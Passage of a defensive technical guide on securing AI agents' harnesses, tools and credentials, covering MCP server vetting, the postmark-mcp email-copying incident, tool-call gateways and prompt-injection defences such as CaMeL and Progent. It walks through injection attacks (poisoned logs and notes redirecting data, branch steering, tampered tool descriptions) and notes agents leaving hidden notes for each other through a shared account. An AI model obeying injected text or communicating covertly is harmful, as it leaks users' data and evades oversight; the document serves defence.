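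An agent that can only read and create tickets can still do harm by copying a private ticket's contents into a new one that more people can see. The proxy allows both requests because each is legitimate, which makes it another of Hardy's confused deputies. Checks on the arguments of each tool call can restrict the agent further, for example by fixing who can see a new ticket, but the proxy can't determine whether the company would want every sentence in it.

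Logs may not reveal an attack. Anthropic points out that after hostile text has led an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call. It therefore prefers to inspect tool results before they reach the model, although inspection adds delay and misses some attacks. An operator can make the log more useful by recording the session, user and resource for each request, so that an investigator can at least see that an agent working on one project began reading another.

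The proxy can also be the weakest part, as Anthropic's custom allowlist proxy was in the Cowork case. An operator who builds its own credential proxy puts all its secrets behind one new program. It is better to start from a widely used proxy, add few rules, and test them with requests that it should block.

### Whose permissions the agent uses

Every request to an outside service arrives under some identity. The agent can use either the account of the person who asked for the work or its own. Anthropic regards the choice as an open question and suspects that the answer may be a blend of the two.

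Letting the agent use the person's account is simple. The agent can't open anything the person can't, and it loses access when the person does. But it can also do everything the person can, most of which the task doesn't need. The service's records may not distinguish the agent's actions from the person's, and blocking the agent may mean locking the person out. Sharing an account is also awkward for an agent that runs on a schedule, like those described in Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, because nobody is present when it acts and the person who set it up may have changed jobs.

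A separate account for the agent can have narrower permissions, and an administrator can suspend it without affecting anyone else. But if many people use the same agent and its account can read the personnel files, an employee who isn't allowed to see them can ask the agent to look. To prevent this, the agent's harness or proxy has to check who is making each request.

Sharing one account among many agents is worse. Many of OpenAI's research workloads used the same password for the package service. Agents in separate runs used that password to leave notes there for one another, without exploiting any flaw. With one account for each run, OpenAI could have limited each run to its own files and traced each note to the run that left it. Separate accounts alone wouldn't have prevented the July break-in, which depended on flaws in the service.

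The most cautious blend gives each session an identity of its own, tied to both the agent and the person. The session may then do only what all three limits allow:

session's permissions = agent's permissions ∩ person's permissions ∩ task's permissions

If the agent may use the issue tracker and the code repository, and the person may use the repository and the payroll system, then a session whose task concerns code can use only the repository. When a service recognises only one account per request, as many do, the operator's proxy has to apply the other limits.

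Managed Agents supports part of this. The operator makes a vault for each end user and specifies it when starting a session, so that the agent acts with that user's credentials and the operator knows on whose behalf it acted. According to Anthropic's documentation, if a session has several vaults with a matching credential, the service uses the first one, so their order can determine whether the agent acts as the user or as the whole team. All agents in a session also share its credentials, so any agent set up to use the same MCP server can act as the user. An operator can give a helper agent less access by leaving that server out of the helper's configuration or running the helper in a separate session.

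## Admitting and limiting each tool

A narrow credential limits what an agent can do at one service, but the tool that uses the credential is a program with its own access. Each new tool adds at least one edge to the effective-reach graph, and the operator should check where each new edge leads before connecting the tool to real systems or data.

### Questions to settle before connecting a tool

The operator can work through a new tool in this order:

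1. Establish where the tool executes. It may run in the sandbox, on the host, on another machine that the company runs, or on an outside company's server.
2. Find out whose permissions it uses, and list what those permissions allow beyond the task.
3. Find out who can change its code and its description after approval. The harness puts the description into the model's input, so a new description can steer the model even if the agent never calls the tool.
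4. List everyone who can put text into what the tool returns.

Here are the answers for two versions of the ticket-filing tool. One is an MCP server installed on the developer's laptop, and the other is a server that the issue tracker's vendor hosts.

| Question | Local ticket server | Remote ticket server |
|---|---|---|
| Where does it run? | On the laptop, outside the sandbox | On the vendor's machines |
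| Whose permissions does it use? | The developer's whole account, plus a token for the tracker | A token for the tracker |
| Who can change it? | The publisher, but only when someone installs a new version | The vendor, at any time |
| Who can write text that it returns? | Anyone who can write a ticket or a comment | Anyone who can write a ticket or a comment, and the vendor |

If nobody can answer one of these questions, the operator should keep the tool away from real data. Anthropic continually reviews the remote tools in its own directory and advises treating all others as untrusted. It suggests running an untrusted tool on fake data first, in an environment where a malicious tool could do little damage.

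### Local and remote tools

An operator can read a local tool's code and pin it, which means installing one exact version and refusing automatic updates. Many local servers start with a command that downloads the package on demand, so the command has to name that version. The server's dependencies need fixed versions too.

A local server usually runs with the user's rights. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *My Credentials, Please*, explain that the approval prompt in a typical set-up controls only whether a call happens. Once the user approves the call, the server can open any file the user can open, regardless of what the tool's description says.

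A remote tool can't open files on the laptop, but it receives everything the agent sends it, and its owner can change it without the operator's company installing anything. The US National Security Agency prefers local servers for private data because they reduce the risk of leaks. That is good advice if the operator confines the local server. An unconfined local server keeps some data from being sent to an outsider, but it has access to the user's whole account. A company can often avoid both problems by running the server on a separate machine of its own, where the company controls the version and the server can't open the laptop's files.

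Anthropic gave up some containment when it moved Claude Cowork's local MCP servers from the virtual machine to the host, partly for compatibility. A flawed server can now reach anything the user's account can, not just what the virtual machine allowed.

Only the servers that need other programs on the host had to move. A server that just converts documents could have stayed inside, though that would have meant maintaining two arrangements. Another option is to run each server on the host in its own process sandbox, with access to only the folders and programs it needs. Huang and colleagues tested this on vulnerable servers and confirmed 150 cases in which the sandbox blocked a harmful request and an ordinary request still worked. They counted only cases that passed both tests, so the figure shows that the approach is practical for many servers but not how often it fails.

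### Changes after approval

NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance released in May, warns that a server users have already approved can often gain new capabilities or data access without further approval. It cites a demonstration in which researchers connected an agent to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious server. The malicious server presented harmless instructions at installation and replaced them after its second use, so a short trial before approval would not have revealed the attack. After the switch, its tool descriptions steered the agent into exposing messages through the trusted server.

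Operators should plan for published entries to change. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed 19,099 servers in the official MCP registry for 89 days and found that 11.9% of entries changed within 30 days. An operator with 20 typical servers can expect two or three changed entries a month. Most of these changes are probably routine, and only 3.3% of servers changed their short public description in that time.

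Storing a hash of each server's description, a short fingerprint computed from the text, and reviewing the entry whenever the hash changes works better than rechecking only the servers that change most often. Bharti found that rechecking the 5% with the most past changes would have caught only about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions changed next.

Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, compared successive versions of 8,900 servers in the same registry. In 40.6% of them, the meaning or destination of an entry had changed while its identifiers stayed the same. A rewritten description was enough to count as a change, and 36.4% of the servers had one. More seriously, 370 servers (4.2%) kept their names but moved their remote address to a different host. MCP doesn't notify clients that have already installed a server when its address changes. Kraishan assumes most of these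 moves were ordinary migrations, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a migration from a takeover.

The operator can't use the registry to detect changes to the tools themselves, because none of its 72,606 version records includes the tool definitions. The operator has to get those from the server and, at approval, should save the server's address and a hash of each tool's name, description and list of arguments. The harness, or a program in front of the tools, can then compare the saved values with the current ones at every connection and suspend any tool that differs until someone has reviewed it.

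This comparison can't detect new code if the tool's description stays the same. *ProbeID* (2026), a study of how to verify a tool's identity, sent identical requests to tools on 16 live servers for up to 77 days. Seven tools' answers changed over time, although every server's recorded version stayed the same. One of the seven was supposed to give changing answers because it reported current conditions. A changed answer is therefore an unreliable sign of new code, and the operator of an agent with remote tools has to rely more on narrow permissions and checks on each call.

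### The postmark-mcp package

In September 2025, postmark-mcp, a package that let agents send messages through the commercial email service Postmark, began secretly copying its users' email to an outsider. The package was an MCP server distributed through the npm registry. Postmark says it had nothing to do with the package and had never published its own MCP server on npm. The impostor built trust over 15 versions before adding the hostile code in version 1.0.16. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, lists the same version. The Hacker News (2025), a security news site, dates that version to 17 September and reports that the developer has since deleted the package from npm.

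Koi, the security company that discovered the change, says people downloaded the package about 1,500 times a week. The number of downloads doesn't show how many organisations sent mail through the altered version.

The server added a hidden recipient to each message, so the copies left as ordinary email through the service the tool was supposed to use. A network allowlist would probably have let them through. Inspecting what the tool returned would not have helped either, because the data was stolen through the outgoing email.

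Pinning an earlier version would have kept the hostile code out, but pinning would not have protected a company that first installed version 1.0.16, which already contained the code that carried out the theft. Koi's software flagged the package because its behaviour changed between versions, which is a good reason to review updates before installing them. The operator could also have asked Postmark whether the package was genuine. If the agent wrote only to known addresses, restricting recipients at the email service would have limited the damage even if nobody suspected the package.

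### Matching defences to failures

A tool may be malicious, as postmark-mcp became. It may come from an honest developer but contain a flaw that lets an attacker misuse it. Or it may work correctly but return hostile text that someone else wrote, as when a code-hosting connector fetches a poisoned README file. The usual defences work better against some of these threats than others.

| Defence | Malicious tool | Sound tool with a flaw | Sound tool that returns hostile text |
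|---|---|---|---|
| Version pinning | Keeps out a later hostile update, but not hostile code in the approved version | Preserves the flaw until someone updates the tool | No effect |
| Code review | Can find hostile code, if the reviewed code is what runs | Can find the flaw before an attacker does | No effect on text from outside |
| Output inspection | May catch hostile instructions, but misses theft in the background | May catch a secret in the result | Catches some attacks before the model reads them |
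| Narrow permissions | Limit what the tool can take or change | Limit what an attacker gains | Limit what the misled agent can do next |

An operator who pins a tool to one version and never updates it avoids new hostile code but keeps every old flaw. Automatic updates can fix those flaws, but they can also install hostile code before anyone has reviewed it. The NSA advises organisations to record each tool's version and patch history and to follow vulnerability notices. The operator can then keep the tool pinned until a notice appears, review the new version, and pin the tool to that version, acting quickly if the flaw is serious.

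Narrow permissions limit the damage in every column, even when nobody notices the attack. When a tool returns hostile text, the permissions of the agent's other tools may matter most. A read-only file connector does no damage itself by returning a README with malicious instructions, but the agent may then follow them using a tool that can publish. The NSA describes a GitHub server that users had given blanket access, so a malicious or compromised tool could read private repositories and publish their contents in public ones. Limiting the server's token to one repository would have prevented this.

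Output inspection needs to cover all tools that fetch outside text, because even a reputable tool can return a poisoned page. In Claude Code and Cowork, tool calls pass through proxies that can inspect the results before the model receives them. Anthropic says a small, fast model can do the inspection, which keeps the delay down.

### How common flaws are

Kraishan's census gives the broadest recent estimate of weaknesses in MCP servers. It covers the 21,643 servers listed in the official registry as of August 2026 and the source code of 14,353 of them. A program searched the code for patterns that suggest eight kinds of weakness. To estimate the program's error rate, Kraishan checked 294 of its findings by hand, along with 120 files in which it had found nothing.

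The program reported at least one high-severity weakness in 11.1% of the scanned servers. After correcting for false alarms, Kraishan puts the share at about 7.6%. Most of these servers accept network connections without authentication, for example by listening to every machine on the network instead of only their own. The correction is large for some kinds of flaw. Of 42 reports of command injection, where input to a tool runs as a command, only seven were real. An operator who runs this type of scanner on a new tool should expect many false alarms.

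The census found no openly hostile instructions in tool descriptions, but it could have missed disguised ones. A server's popularity was only slightly reassuring, since 7.5% of the most popular tenth had an uncorrected high-severity finding. Kraishan alone labelled the findings, and the patterns don't prove that anyone could exploit them.

The 7.6% also excludes tools that open files outside their intended folder, because none of the eight categories covers that flaw. Huang and colleagues looked for it specifically. They collected 21,097 servers from nine registries and were able to examine the tools of 4,806. Of those, 787 (16.4%) could work with files although their main purpose was unrelated to files. This is only a rough signal of excess permissions, because some of these servers may have good reason to write to disk, for instance to save notes between sessions.

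Their 150 confirmed cases are stronger evidence. In most of them, the researchers put a fake secret outside the folder the tool should have used, and the tool returned it. They don't report how many candidates they tested this way, so the 150 cases don't give a rate. They also used a language model to help draft each tool's proper limits but did not measure how accurate those limits were.

Two of the flaws they describe were in Anthropic's Git server, which lets agents work with version-control repositories. One tool could turn almost any folder the user could write to into a repository, and another could add outside files to an existing repository. Either flaw could expose private keys to the agent through normal-looking results. Updates removed the first tool and made the second use Git's own command-line program, which rejects outside files. Anthropic created MCP and its server still had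 these flaws, so the operator can't assume a server from a well-known developer is free of such mistakes.

Two other studies tested running software. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested 414 servers reachable from the internet in July 2026 and found 68 reportable vulnerabilities. The study also found that 91.8% of the servers lacked OAuth, a standard way to authorise access. That share isn't a vulnerability rate, because some of these servers may use another login method or offer only public information. Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *VIPER-MCP*, scanned 39,884 code repositories for three kinds of flaw and used an agent to confirm 106 previously unknown vulnerabilities. This is a minimum count of the flaws their method could trigger.

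These figures measure different things, so they can't be added or averaged. But they show that flaws are common enough that an operator has reason to confine every local server, including those that pass a code review.

### Checking each call

Confining the server limits the damage it can do to the machine, but the operator also needs to limit what the agent can request from the server. A tool-call gateway is a program between the harness and the tools that applies the operator's rules to each request. It can make four kinds of check, the last of which requires support from the service.

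First, the gateway forwards only requests for tools on an allowlist. If a server offers 12 tools and the job needs two, the gateway can hide the other ten, so their descriptions never reach the model. Each entry on the list should identify the server as well as the tool. The NSA reports that some systems look up tools by name alone, which has let attackers substitute their own code by giving it a matching name.

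The gateway then checks the arguments. It can reject a request with missing fields, excessive length or values outside a permitted range, and it can set some values itself so that the model can't choose them. It should check file paths against a boundary that the operator set in advance. Huang and colleagues explain that if Anthropic's Git server checked only whether files were inside a repository, an agent could create a repository in a sensitive folder and its later requests for the files there would pass.

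Volume limits cap the number of requests in a session and the size of each. They can stop an agent from deleting a thousand records or copying out a whole database, but they do little to protect a short secret.

Finally, the service behind the tool should check the authorisation again, because the gateway's rules may contain a mistake or a request may bypass the gateway. The service also has the current list of who may do what, while the gateway may have an old copy.

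Suppose the company with the build-repair agent lets it read and create tickets in a project called "builds". A ticket may contain up to 4,000 characters and no attachments, only the team may see it, and the agent may create at most five per session. Hostile text in a build log now persuades the agent to put a 3,000-character configuration file in a ticket in the public "support" project. The request goes through these steps:

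1. The gateway checks the server and the tool. The agent may create tickets on this server, so the gateway continues.
2. It checks the arguments. The ticket is short enough, but the project is "support", so the gateway refuses the request and records it.
3. The agent tries again with the project "builds". The arguments now pass, and the gateway sets the ticket's visibility to the team, whatever the request contains.
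4. This is the session's second new ticket, so the gateway forwards the request.
5. The tracker checks the session's token, which permits new tickets only in "builds", and creates the ticket. If a mistake in the gateway's rules had let the first request through, the tracker would have refused it at this point.
6. The gateway inspects the tracker's reply and passes it to the harness.

The checks kept the file from the public, but a copy is now in a ticket that the whole team can read. Another agent that reads tickets could copy it elsewhere. The volume limit allows 5 × 4,000 = 20,000 characters per session, enough for 500 keys of 40 characters each. To keep the file out of tickets altogether, the operator would have to hide it from the agent or control where data can go after the agent has read it.

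### Requests that bypass the gateway

A gateway can apply these rules because an MCP call arrives as a structured message with the tool's name and arguments. A shell command doesn't produce such a message. The harness sends it to the sandbox as a line of text, and any program it starts can contact the tracker directly, through the tracker's web interface or command-line program. An agent with a working credential can delete tickets that way, even though the gateway would refuse the same action as a tool call.

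The operator could also send the text of every shell command to the gateway for approval. That would stop some obvious misuse, but a command may only name a script, and its text wouldn't show what the script does. Making the gateway the only route to the tracker is more reliable. The sandbox's network rules should block the tracker's address, and the token should stay outside the sandbox, so that shell commands have neither a connection to the tracker nor a credential for it. The operator should also check whether any other permitted service can forward requests to the tracker.

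A gateway also cannot monitor what a server does after it receives a permitted request. The altered postmark-mcp package, for example, could add its hidden recipient after a gateway had approved the message. The server's sandbox, its narrow token and the checks at the service have to limit what the server can do at that stage.

Combinations of tools are another weakness. Huang and colleagues point out that one tool may write a file that a second tool later reads, so the pair exceeds its limits even though each tool stays within its own. Checking each call separately will not detect this.

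The NSA considers MCP-aware security proxies limited and still maturing, and advises caution when they handle sensitive data. It also recommends using the operating system to isolate each tool and sending outgoing connections through a filtering proxy that permits only specific addresses and methods. A mistake in the gateway then doesn't remove every limit.

The agency also advises organisations to prefer maintained projects, since many popular servers are no longer maintained, and to scan their networks regularly for unapproved servers. They should log each call with its exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, a hash of the result. The agency also suggests adding signatures and expiry times to MCP messages. A signature can show that a message came from the approved server and that nobody altered it on the way, but an approved server that turns malicious can still sign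 its messages.

The guidance also proposes grouping tools by the sensitivity of the data they handle, so that a weather service, for example, stays apart from health records. To get the full benefit, the operator should run each group in a separate agent session. In the WhatsApp demonstration, the malicious server could exploit the trusted one because the same agent used both.

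## Restricting what the loop does with untrusted data

A tool gateway receives the name and arguments of each call, but no record of where the arguments came from. A request to email a report to an outside address looks the same whether the user typed the address or the model found it in a poisoned file. The harness could tell these cases apart, because it receives every tool result before the model does. An ordinary harness loses this information when it puts instructions and results into one list of messages.

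Several defences change the loop to restrict which text the model reads or which data each tool may receive. Most are available only to an operator who can rewrite the harness.

### One model plans, another reads

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model takes the user's request, plans the work and can call tools, but never reads text that an outsider might have written. A quarantined model reads that text and has no tools. A controller, which is an ordinary program, sits between them, stores the untrusted text and refers to it by variable names.

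If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the system works like this:

1. The privileged model requests the email. The controller fetches it, stores it as VAR1 and tells the model only that name.
2. The privileged model requests a summary of VAR1, and the controller passes the real text to the quarantined model.
3. The quarantined model writes the summary. The controller stores it as VAR2 and reports that it is ready.
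4. The privileged model tells the controller to show VAR2 to the user.

If the email contains an order to delete the inbox, the quarantined model may try to obey, but it has no tool for deleting anything. The privileged model never sees the order. The controller may pass on the quarantined model's answers only if it can verify them completely, for example by checking that each is one of five permitted categories.

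Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. The summary can also leak data if it contains a link or image whose address includes private text, so the controller should display only approved addresses.

The pattern has another weakness, which Willison learned of two years later. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model makes a correct plan without reading the notes. But the quarantined model has to find the address in them, and hostile text there can make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then sends the document to the attacker.

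### How CaMeL checks where data came from

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues identified this weakness in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) and proposed a system called CaMeL to fix it. Willison (2025) explains the design in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. The privileged model writes its whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program, tags each value with its source and with who may read it, and tracks which values are computed from others. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags on the arguments against a policy.

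CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, but unlike Hardy's capabilities, they don't grant permission. A tag only describes a value, and the policy determines where the value may go.

Here is Bob's request again, after an attacker has added a sentence to the meeting notes:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a program. It will open the notes, extract the document's name and Bob's address, fetch the document and email it.
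2. The interpreter opens the notes and tags their contents as untrusted.
3. The quarantined model looks for Bob's address, follows the attacker's sentence and returns the attacker's address. The program accepts only an email address here, so the model can't return further instructions.
4. The interpreter tags the address as untrusted, because it came from the notes.
5. The program tries to send the email. The policy allows sending only to recipients the user already trusts. The attacker's address isn't one of them, so the interpreter refuses the call.

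The interpreter doesn't have to recognise an attack to do this, so it would also refuse Bob's real address if Bob weren't already a trusted recipient. Such data-flow rules make an agent less useful because people often keep the addresses they need in documents. The operator can have the system ask the user instead of refusing, but users approve most of the prompts they see. CaMeL's developers acknowledge this problem, and that someone has to write and maintain the policies.

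Dividing the work between models can also protect privacy. The privileged model never receives tool results, so an operator could use a vendor's powerful model for planning and a small local one for reading private files.

### What the protection costs

Most tests of these defences use AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, messaging, banking and travel tasks. The original version, described in *AgentDojo* (2024), has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security cases, each of which combines a task with an attack hidden in the data. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), a program determines whether an attack succeeded by checking the final state, such as whether money moved, so the result doesn't depend on grading by a model.

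CaMeL's developers wrote that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports a test of CaMeL's released code in which none of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the rival. No successes in 629 attempts means, with 95% confidence, a true success rate below about 0.5% for attacks like these, which AgentDojo's creators described as relatively simple. Because the comparison is with another defence, it doesn't show how many tasks the same model would complete with none.

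*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) tested five models with and without CaMeL. In the first test, a coordinating agent shared 112 industrial maintenance tasks among four specialised agents. CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, and by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

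Their second test was a version of AgentDojo with the tools divided among several agents. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. The benefit varied greatly between models. CaMeL cut the rate from 36.1% to 0.5% for the older GPT-4.1, but no attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without it. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's result may be due more to the benchmark's attacks than to general resistance, because attackers who adapt have broken every leading model in other tests.

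These tests ran CaMeL without any data-flow policies, so rules like the recipient check did not contribute to the 21.6-point loss. The loss came from committing to a plan before seeing any data. Sometimes an agent learns only from a tool's result that it needs another step, and a fixed plan can't add one. In other cases, a helper agent returned data for the wrong machine or period, and the plan continued anyway. An operator who also turns on data-flow policies should expect more tasks to fail. Someone also has to document every tool's output format in advance, because the planning model writes code for results it will never see.

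Longer tasks make planning harder. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the design to agents that operate a desktop, and its plans average 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five calls and four branches on AgentDojo. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested existing defences on open-ended tasks that change as the agent works, and nearly all the defences that had near-perfect results on older benchmarks struggled. A coding agent will probably have the same difficulty, because debugging is mostly reading a result and deciding what to try next.

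*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) presents FIDES, an alternative that tracks data without fixing the whole plan. It labels data by source and sensitivity and hides selected pieces from the planning model. Its developers report a modest loss of usefulness on AgentDojo. As with CaMeL, someone has to decide in advance which sources to trust.

### Attacks that CaMeL doesn't stop

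CaMeL trusts the user's request. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, an employee pasted the hostile prompt into Claude Code, so CaMeL's privileged model would have treated the theft as part of the user's task and might have included it in the plan. Separating the models would not have helped, though a data-flow policy could still have blocked the outgoing request.

An attacker can also change what the agent writes to a legitimate recipient. If the user asks for a summary of a document, hostile text in that document can make the summary false. The plan and the recipient are both correct, so neither check blocks the message.

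Untrusted data can determine which of the steps already in the plan are run. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. Suppose a plan for the build-repair agent merges a change if the log shows success and files a ticket if it doesn't. An attacker who can write to the log can cause the merge. The operator should therefore assume that an attacker might trigger any action in any branch.

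The interpreter can also lose track of where a value came from when the program skips a branch, as *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes. For example, a program might set a value to "no" and change it to "yes" only if a private file contains a certain word. If the word is absent, the program skips the change and the interpreter leaves the value's tag alone, although "no" now reveals that the file lacks the word. One such answer reveals very little, but CaMeL retries after some failures, and Peters-Gill and colleagues note that the pattern of failures can reveal more over repeated attempts.

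A more serious problem arises when agents call one another. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated it with a request to send Julie a Slack summary of job applicants. A database agent fetched the records, a coordinating agent summarised them, and a notification agent sent the message. Each agent ran CaMeL correctly, but the coordinating agent included the summary in its request to the notification agent, which treats its caller as its user. A hostile sentence from the database therefore reached the notification agent's planning model as a trusted instruction, and the agent also emailed the data to an outside address.

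They prove that, under mild assumptions, protecting each agent separately can never fully protect a system with more than one agent and at least one source of untrusted data. Their fix, multi-CaMeL, gives each call between agents two channels. One carries instructions and may not contain anything derived from a tool's output, while the other carries data with its tags attached. In their tests, multi-CaMeL stopped every remaining attack but lowered the task completion rate by another 3.2 percentage points on average. It also has the same tracking gap as CaMeL.

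*CaMeLoT* (2026) combines CaMeL with temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events, with the aim of verifying properties before anything runs.

### Six patterns for narrower agents

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. They recommend building agents that can't do arbitrary tasks. Once such an agent has read untrusted text, the text must be unable to trigger any harmful action. They describe six ways to achieve this:

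| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker may still be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Trigger a listed action, if the attacker writes the request |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any results | Change what the calls contain, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, which a later step combines with the others | Get their own document misjudged |
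| Two models | A planning model handles untrusted text only by name | Change a value that the reading model extracts |
| Code, then execute | The model writes its plan as a program, as in CaMeL | Change data the program handles, unless a policy checks it |
| Context minimisation | The harness removes the user's prompt before the model answers | Influence the step that ran before the removal |

Map-reduce limits what an attacker can do by giving each model a narrow task. Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. A separate model checks each file and returns only whether that file is an invoice. The most an attacker can achieve with a hostile file is to have it classed as an invoice, which they could also do by submitting a fake one.

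Beurer-Kellner and colleagues work through ten such applications, from customer service to software engineering. They explain why each design limits an attacker, but they don't measure how often attacks succeed. The designs also make agents less useful, though it is hard to measure by how much. If the build-repair agent's reading model may only classify a build log as one of eight known failures, hostile text in the log can at worst cause the agent to choose the wrong repair, but the agent can't help with any other kind of failure.

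### Permission rules for each task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) keeps the ordinary loop and changes the agent's permissions as the agent works. A policy is a list of rules about tool names and arguments, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request alone, before the agent has read anything from outside. The model then proposes changes to the policy as the agent learns more.

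An SMT solver, a program that settles questions of formal logic, compares each proposal with the current policy. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if:

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

In words, the new policy may not allow anything that the old one didn't. Any other change needs approval.

Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. In the email, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's Slack account. The agent needs more tools for this, so the policy change requires approval. When the agent looks up the user's Slack name, Progent automatically restricts posting to that name. One of the recent messages then contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Even if this instruction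 leads the model that writes the rules to add an email permission, the solver will classify the change as an expansion, which requires approval.

In tests with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, a benchmark with ten kinds of agent, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that the agents remained about as useful. In the *SecureClaw* comparison, Progent completed 59 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, about twice as many as CaMeL.

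The tests approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user, so the solver never prevented a change. The 1.0% therefore measures how well GPT-4o writes rules and doesn't test the guarantee. Using the first policy without updates gave 2.5%, and careful human review of every expansion gave 0%. Only 6% of updates needed approval, which leaves a reviewer more time for each one. Review is still hard, because Alice's genuine list and the attacker's order both arrive by email and both require new tools.

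Progent also checks an argument's value but not where it came from. In Bob's case, the first policy might allow email to any address, because nobody knows Bob's address yet. After reading the poisoned notes, the rule-writing model might propose allowing only the attacker's address. Because this change narrows the policy, it would take effect without approval. CaMeL's recipient check would stop the email. Shi and colleagues also exclude attacks that stay within the task's permissions, such as text that persuades a shopping agent to prefer the attacker's product.

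### Do inner defences see more?

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAFEHARNESS*, argue that a guard outside the harness is partly blind. It sees the next tool call, but not the poisoned result that led to it. Their system, SafeHarness, puts four defences inside the loop:

- A filter cleans incoming text and records its source.
- A verifier checks each proposed call, first with fixed rules and then, in doubtful cases, with a judge model.
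- A permission layer gives each tool a risk level and a token that expires, and detects changes to tool descriptions.
- A recovery layer saves the agent's files and memory, restores them after an attack and reduces its permissions for a while.

The layers share information. For instance, if more than 30% of the last 20 actions broke a rule, the judge model has to review every later call.

Lin and colleagues tested SafeHarness on 200 tasks with simulated tools, using five types of attack and the DeepSeek-V3.2 model. With a simple loop and the model's faster mode, SafeHarness reduced the attack success rate from 49.2% to 26.4%. The share of tasks that got a meaningful response fell only slightly, from 95.25% to 94.25%. In a loop where a second agent reviewed the first one's actions, SafeHarness reduced attack success from 39.4% to 20.2%, but the response rate fell from 86.5% to 77.9%.

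They also tested other defences on the simple loop. An outside filter reduced attack success to 45.0%, and a deeper system that audits the agent's reasoning reduced it to 44.8%. A plain safety instruction in the model's prompt reduced it further, to 38.7%, although it inspects nothing. With the reviewing agent, 62.3% of attacked tasks were both complete and safe under that instruction, compared with 59.4% under SafeHarness.

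These results are weak evidence that access to more context explains SafeHarness's advantage. SafeHarness also performs more checks than the outside filter, and it blocked 1,152 actions on the simple loop while the filter blocked 88. A better test would run identical checks with and without the internal context. CaMeL is clearer evidence for inner defences, because its recipient check depends on where the address came from, and an ordinary gateway can't determine that from the call.

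A check inside the harness can also fail when the harness fails. Lin and colleagues assume that an attacker can't change the harness's code, which is unsafe to assume if code written by the model runs in the same sandbox as the harness. They leave agents that write and run their own code to future work, so their results provide little evidence about coding agents. CaMeL is also vulnerable to faults in its own loop, since a mistake in the interpreter's tracking can tag hostile data as trusted.

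SafeHarness's judge has further weaknesses. In one check, it sees only 500 characters of context, which may not include the poisoned text. GPT-4o-mini was both the judge inside the loop and the grader of the final results, so if it fails to recognise some kind of unsafe action, it may both allow the action and count it as safe. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that such models may share blind spots, and that they didn't test the defence against attackers who adapt to it.

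The operator should therefore use defences inside the harness for decisions that depend on where data came from, and keep the sandbox, network limits and credentials outside it. A rollback can't recall a sent email, for example, so the limit on who may receive email has to hold even when the verifier is wrong.

### Adding a wrapper or rewriting the loop

The following table compares the measured defences. The tests used different models, tasks and attacks, so the rows don't form a ranking.

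| Defence | Attack success, without and with it | Effect on usefulness | What the operator has to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL in each agent | 12.9% to 0.2% (AgentDojo divided among agents, five models) | 21.6 points fewer tasks completed, in a separate test | The loop |
| Progent | 39.9% to 1.0% (AgentDojo, GPT-4o) | Little change, according to its developers | A few lines of code, or only network addresses |
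| SafeHarness, simple loop | 49.2% to 26.4% (200 simulated tasks, DeepSeek-V3.2) | 1 point fewer tasks answered | Several points in the loop |
| SafeHarness, with a reviewing agent | 39.4% to 20.2% (same tasks and model) | 8.6 points fewer tasks answered | Several points in the loop |

Progent is the easiest to add. A developer can wrap the agent's tool calls with a few lines of code. Someone who can't change the code can route the agent's model and MCP traffic through Progent's proxy. But the proxy doesn't cover tools built into the harness, because calls to them never pass through MCP. In many coding agents, these tools include the shell, which is the most powerful one.

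An operator could copy parts of SafeHarness in a wrapper, using a proxy to filter tool results and a gateway to enforce risk levels. But the operator would need access to the harness's internal state to restore the agent's memory, or to make one check stricter when a different check detects an attack.

CaMeL needs a new agent loop. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) leaves it out of one comparison because a general-purpose proxy in front of the model couldn't reproduce CaMeL's interpreter and policies without replacing the core defence. The two-model pattern and most of the other design patterns also need a new loop, because they determine what the model reads and when. A wrapper could enforce a fixed list of permitted tools but couldn't make the harness finish its plan before the model reads the first result.

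## Containing an agent whose harness someone else wrote

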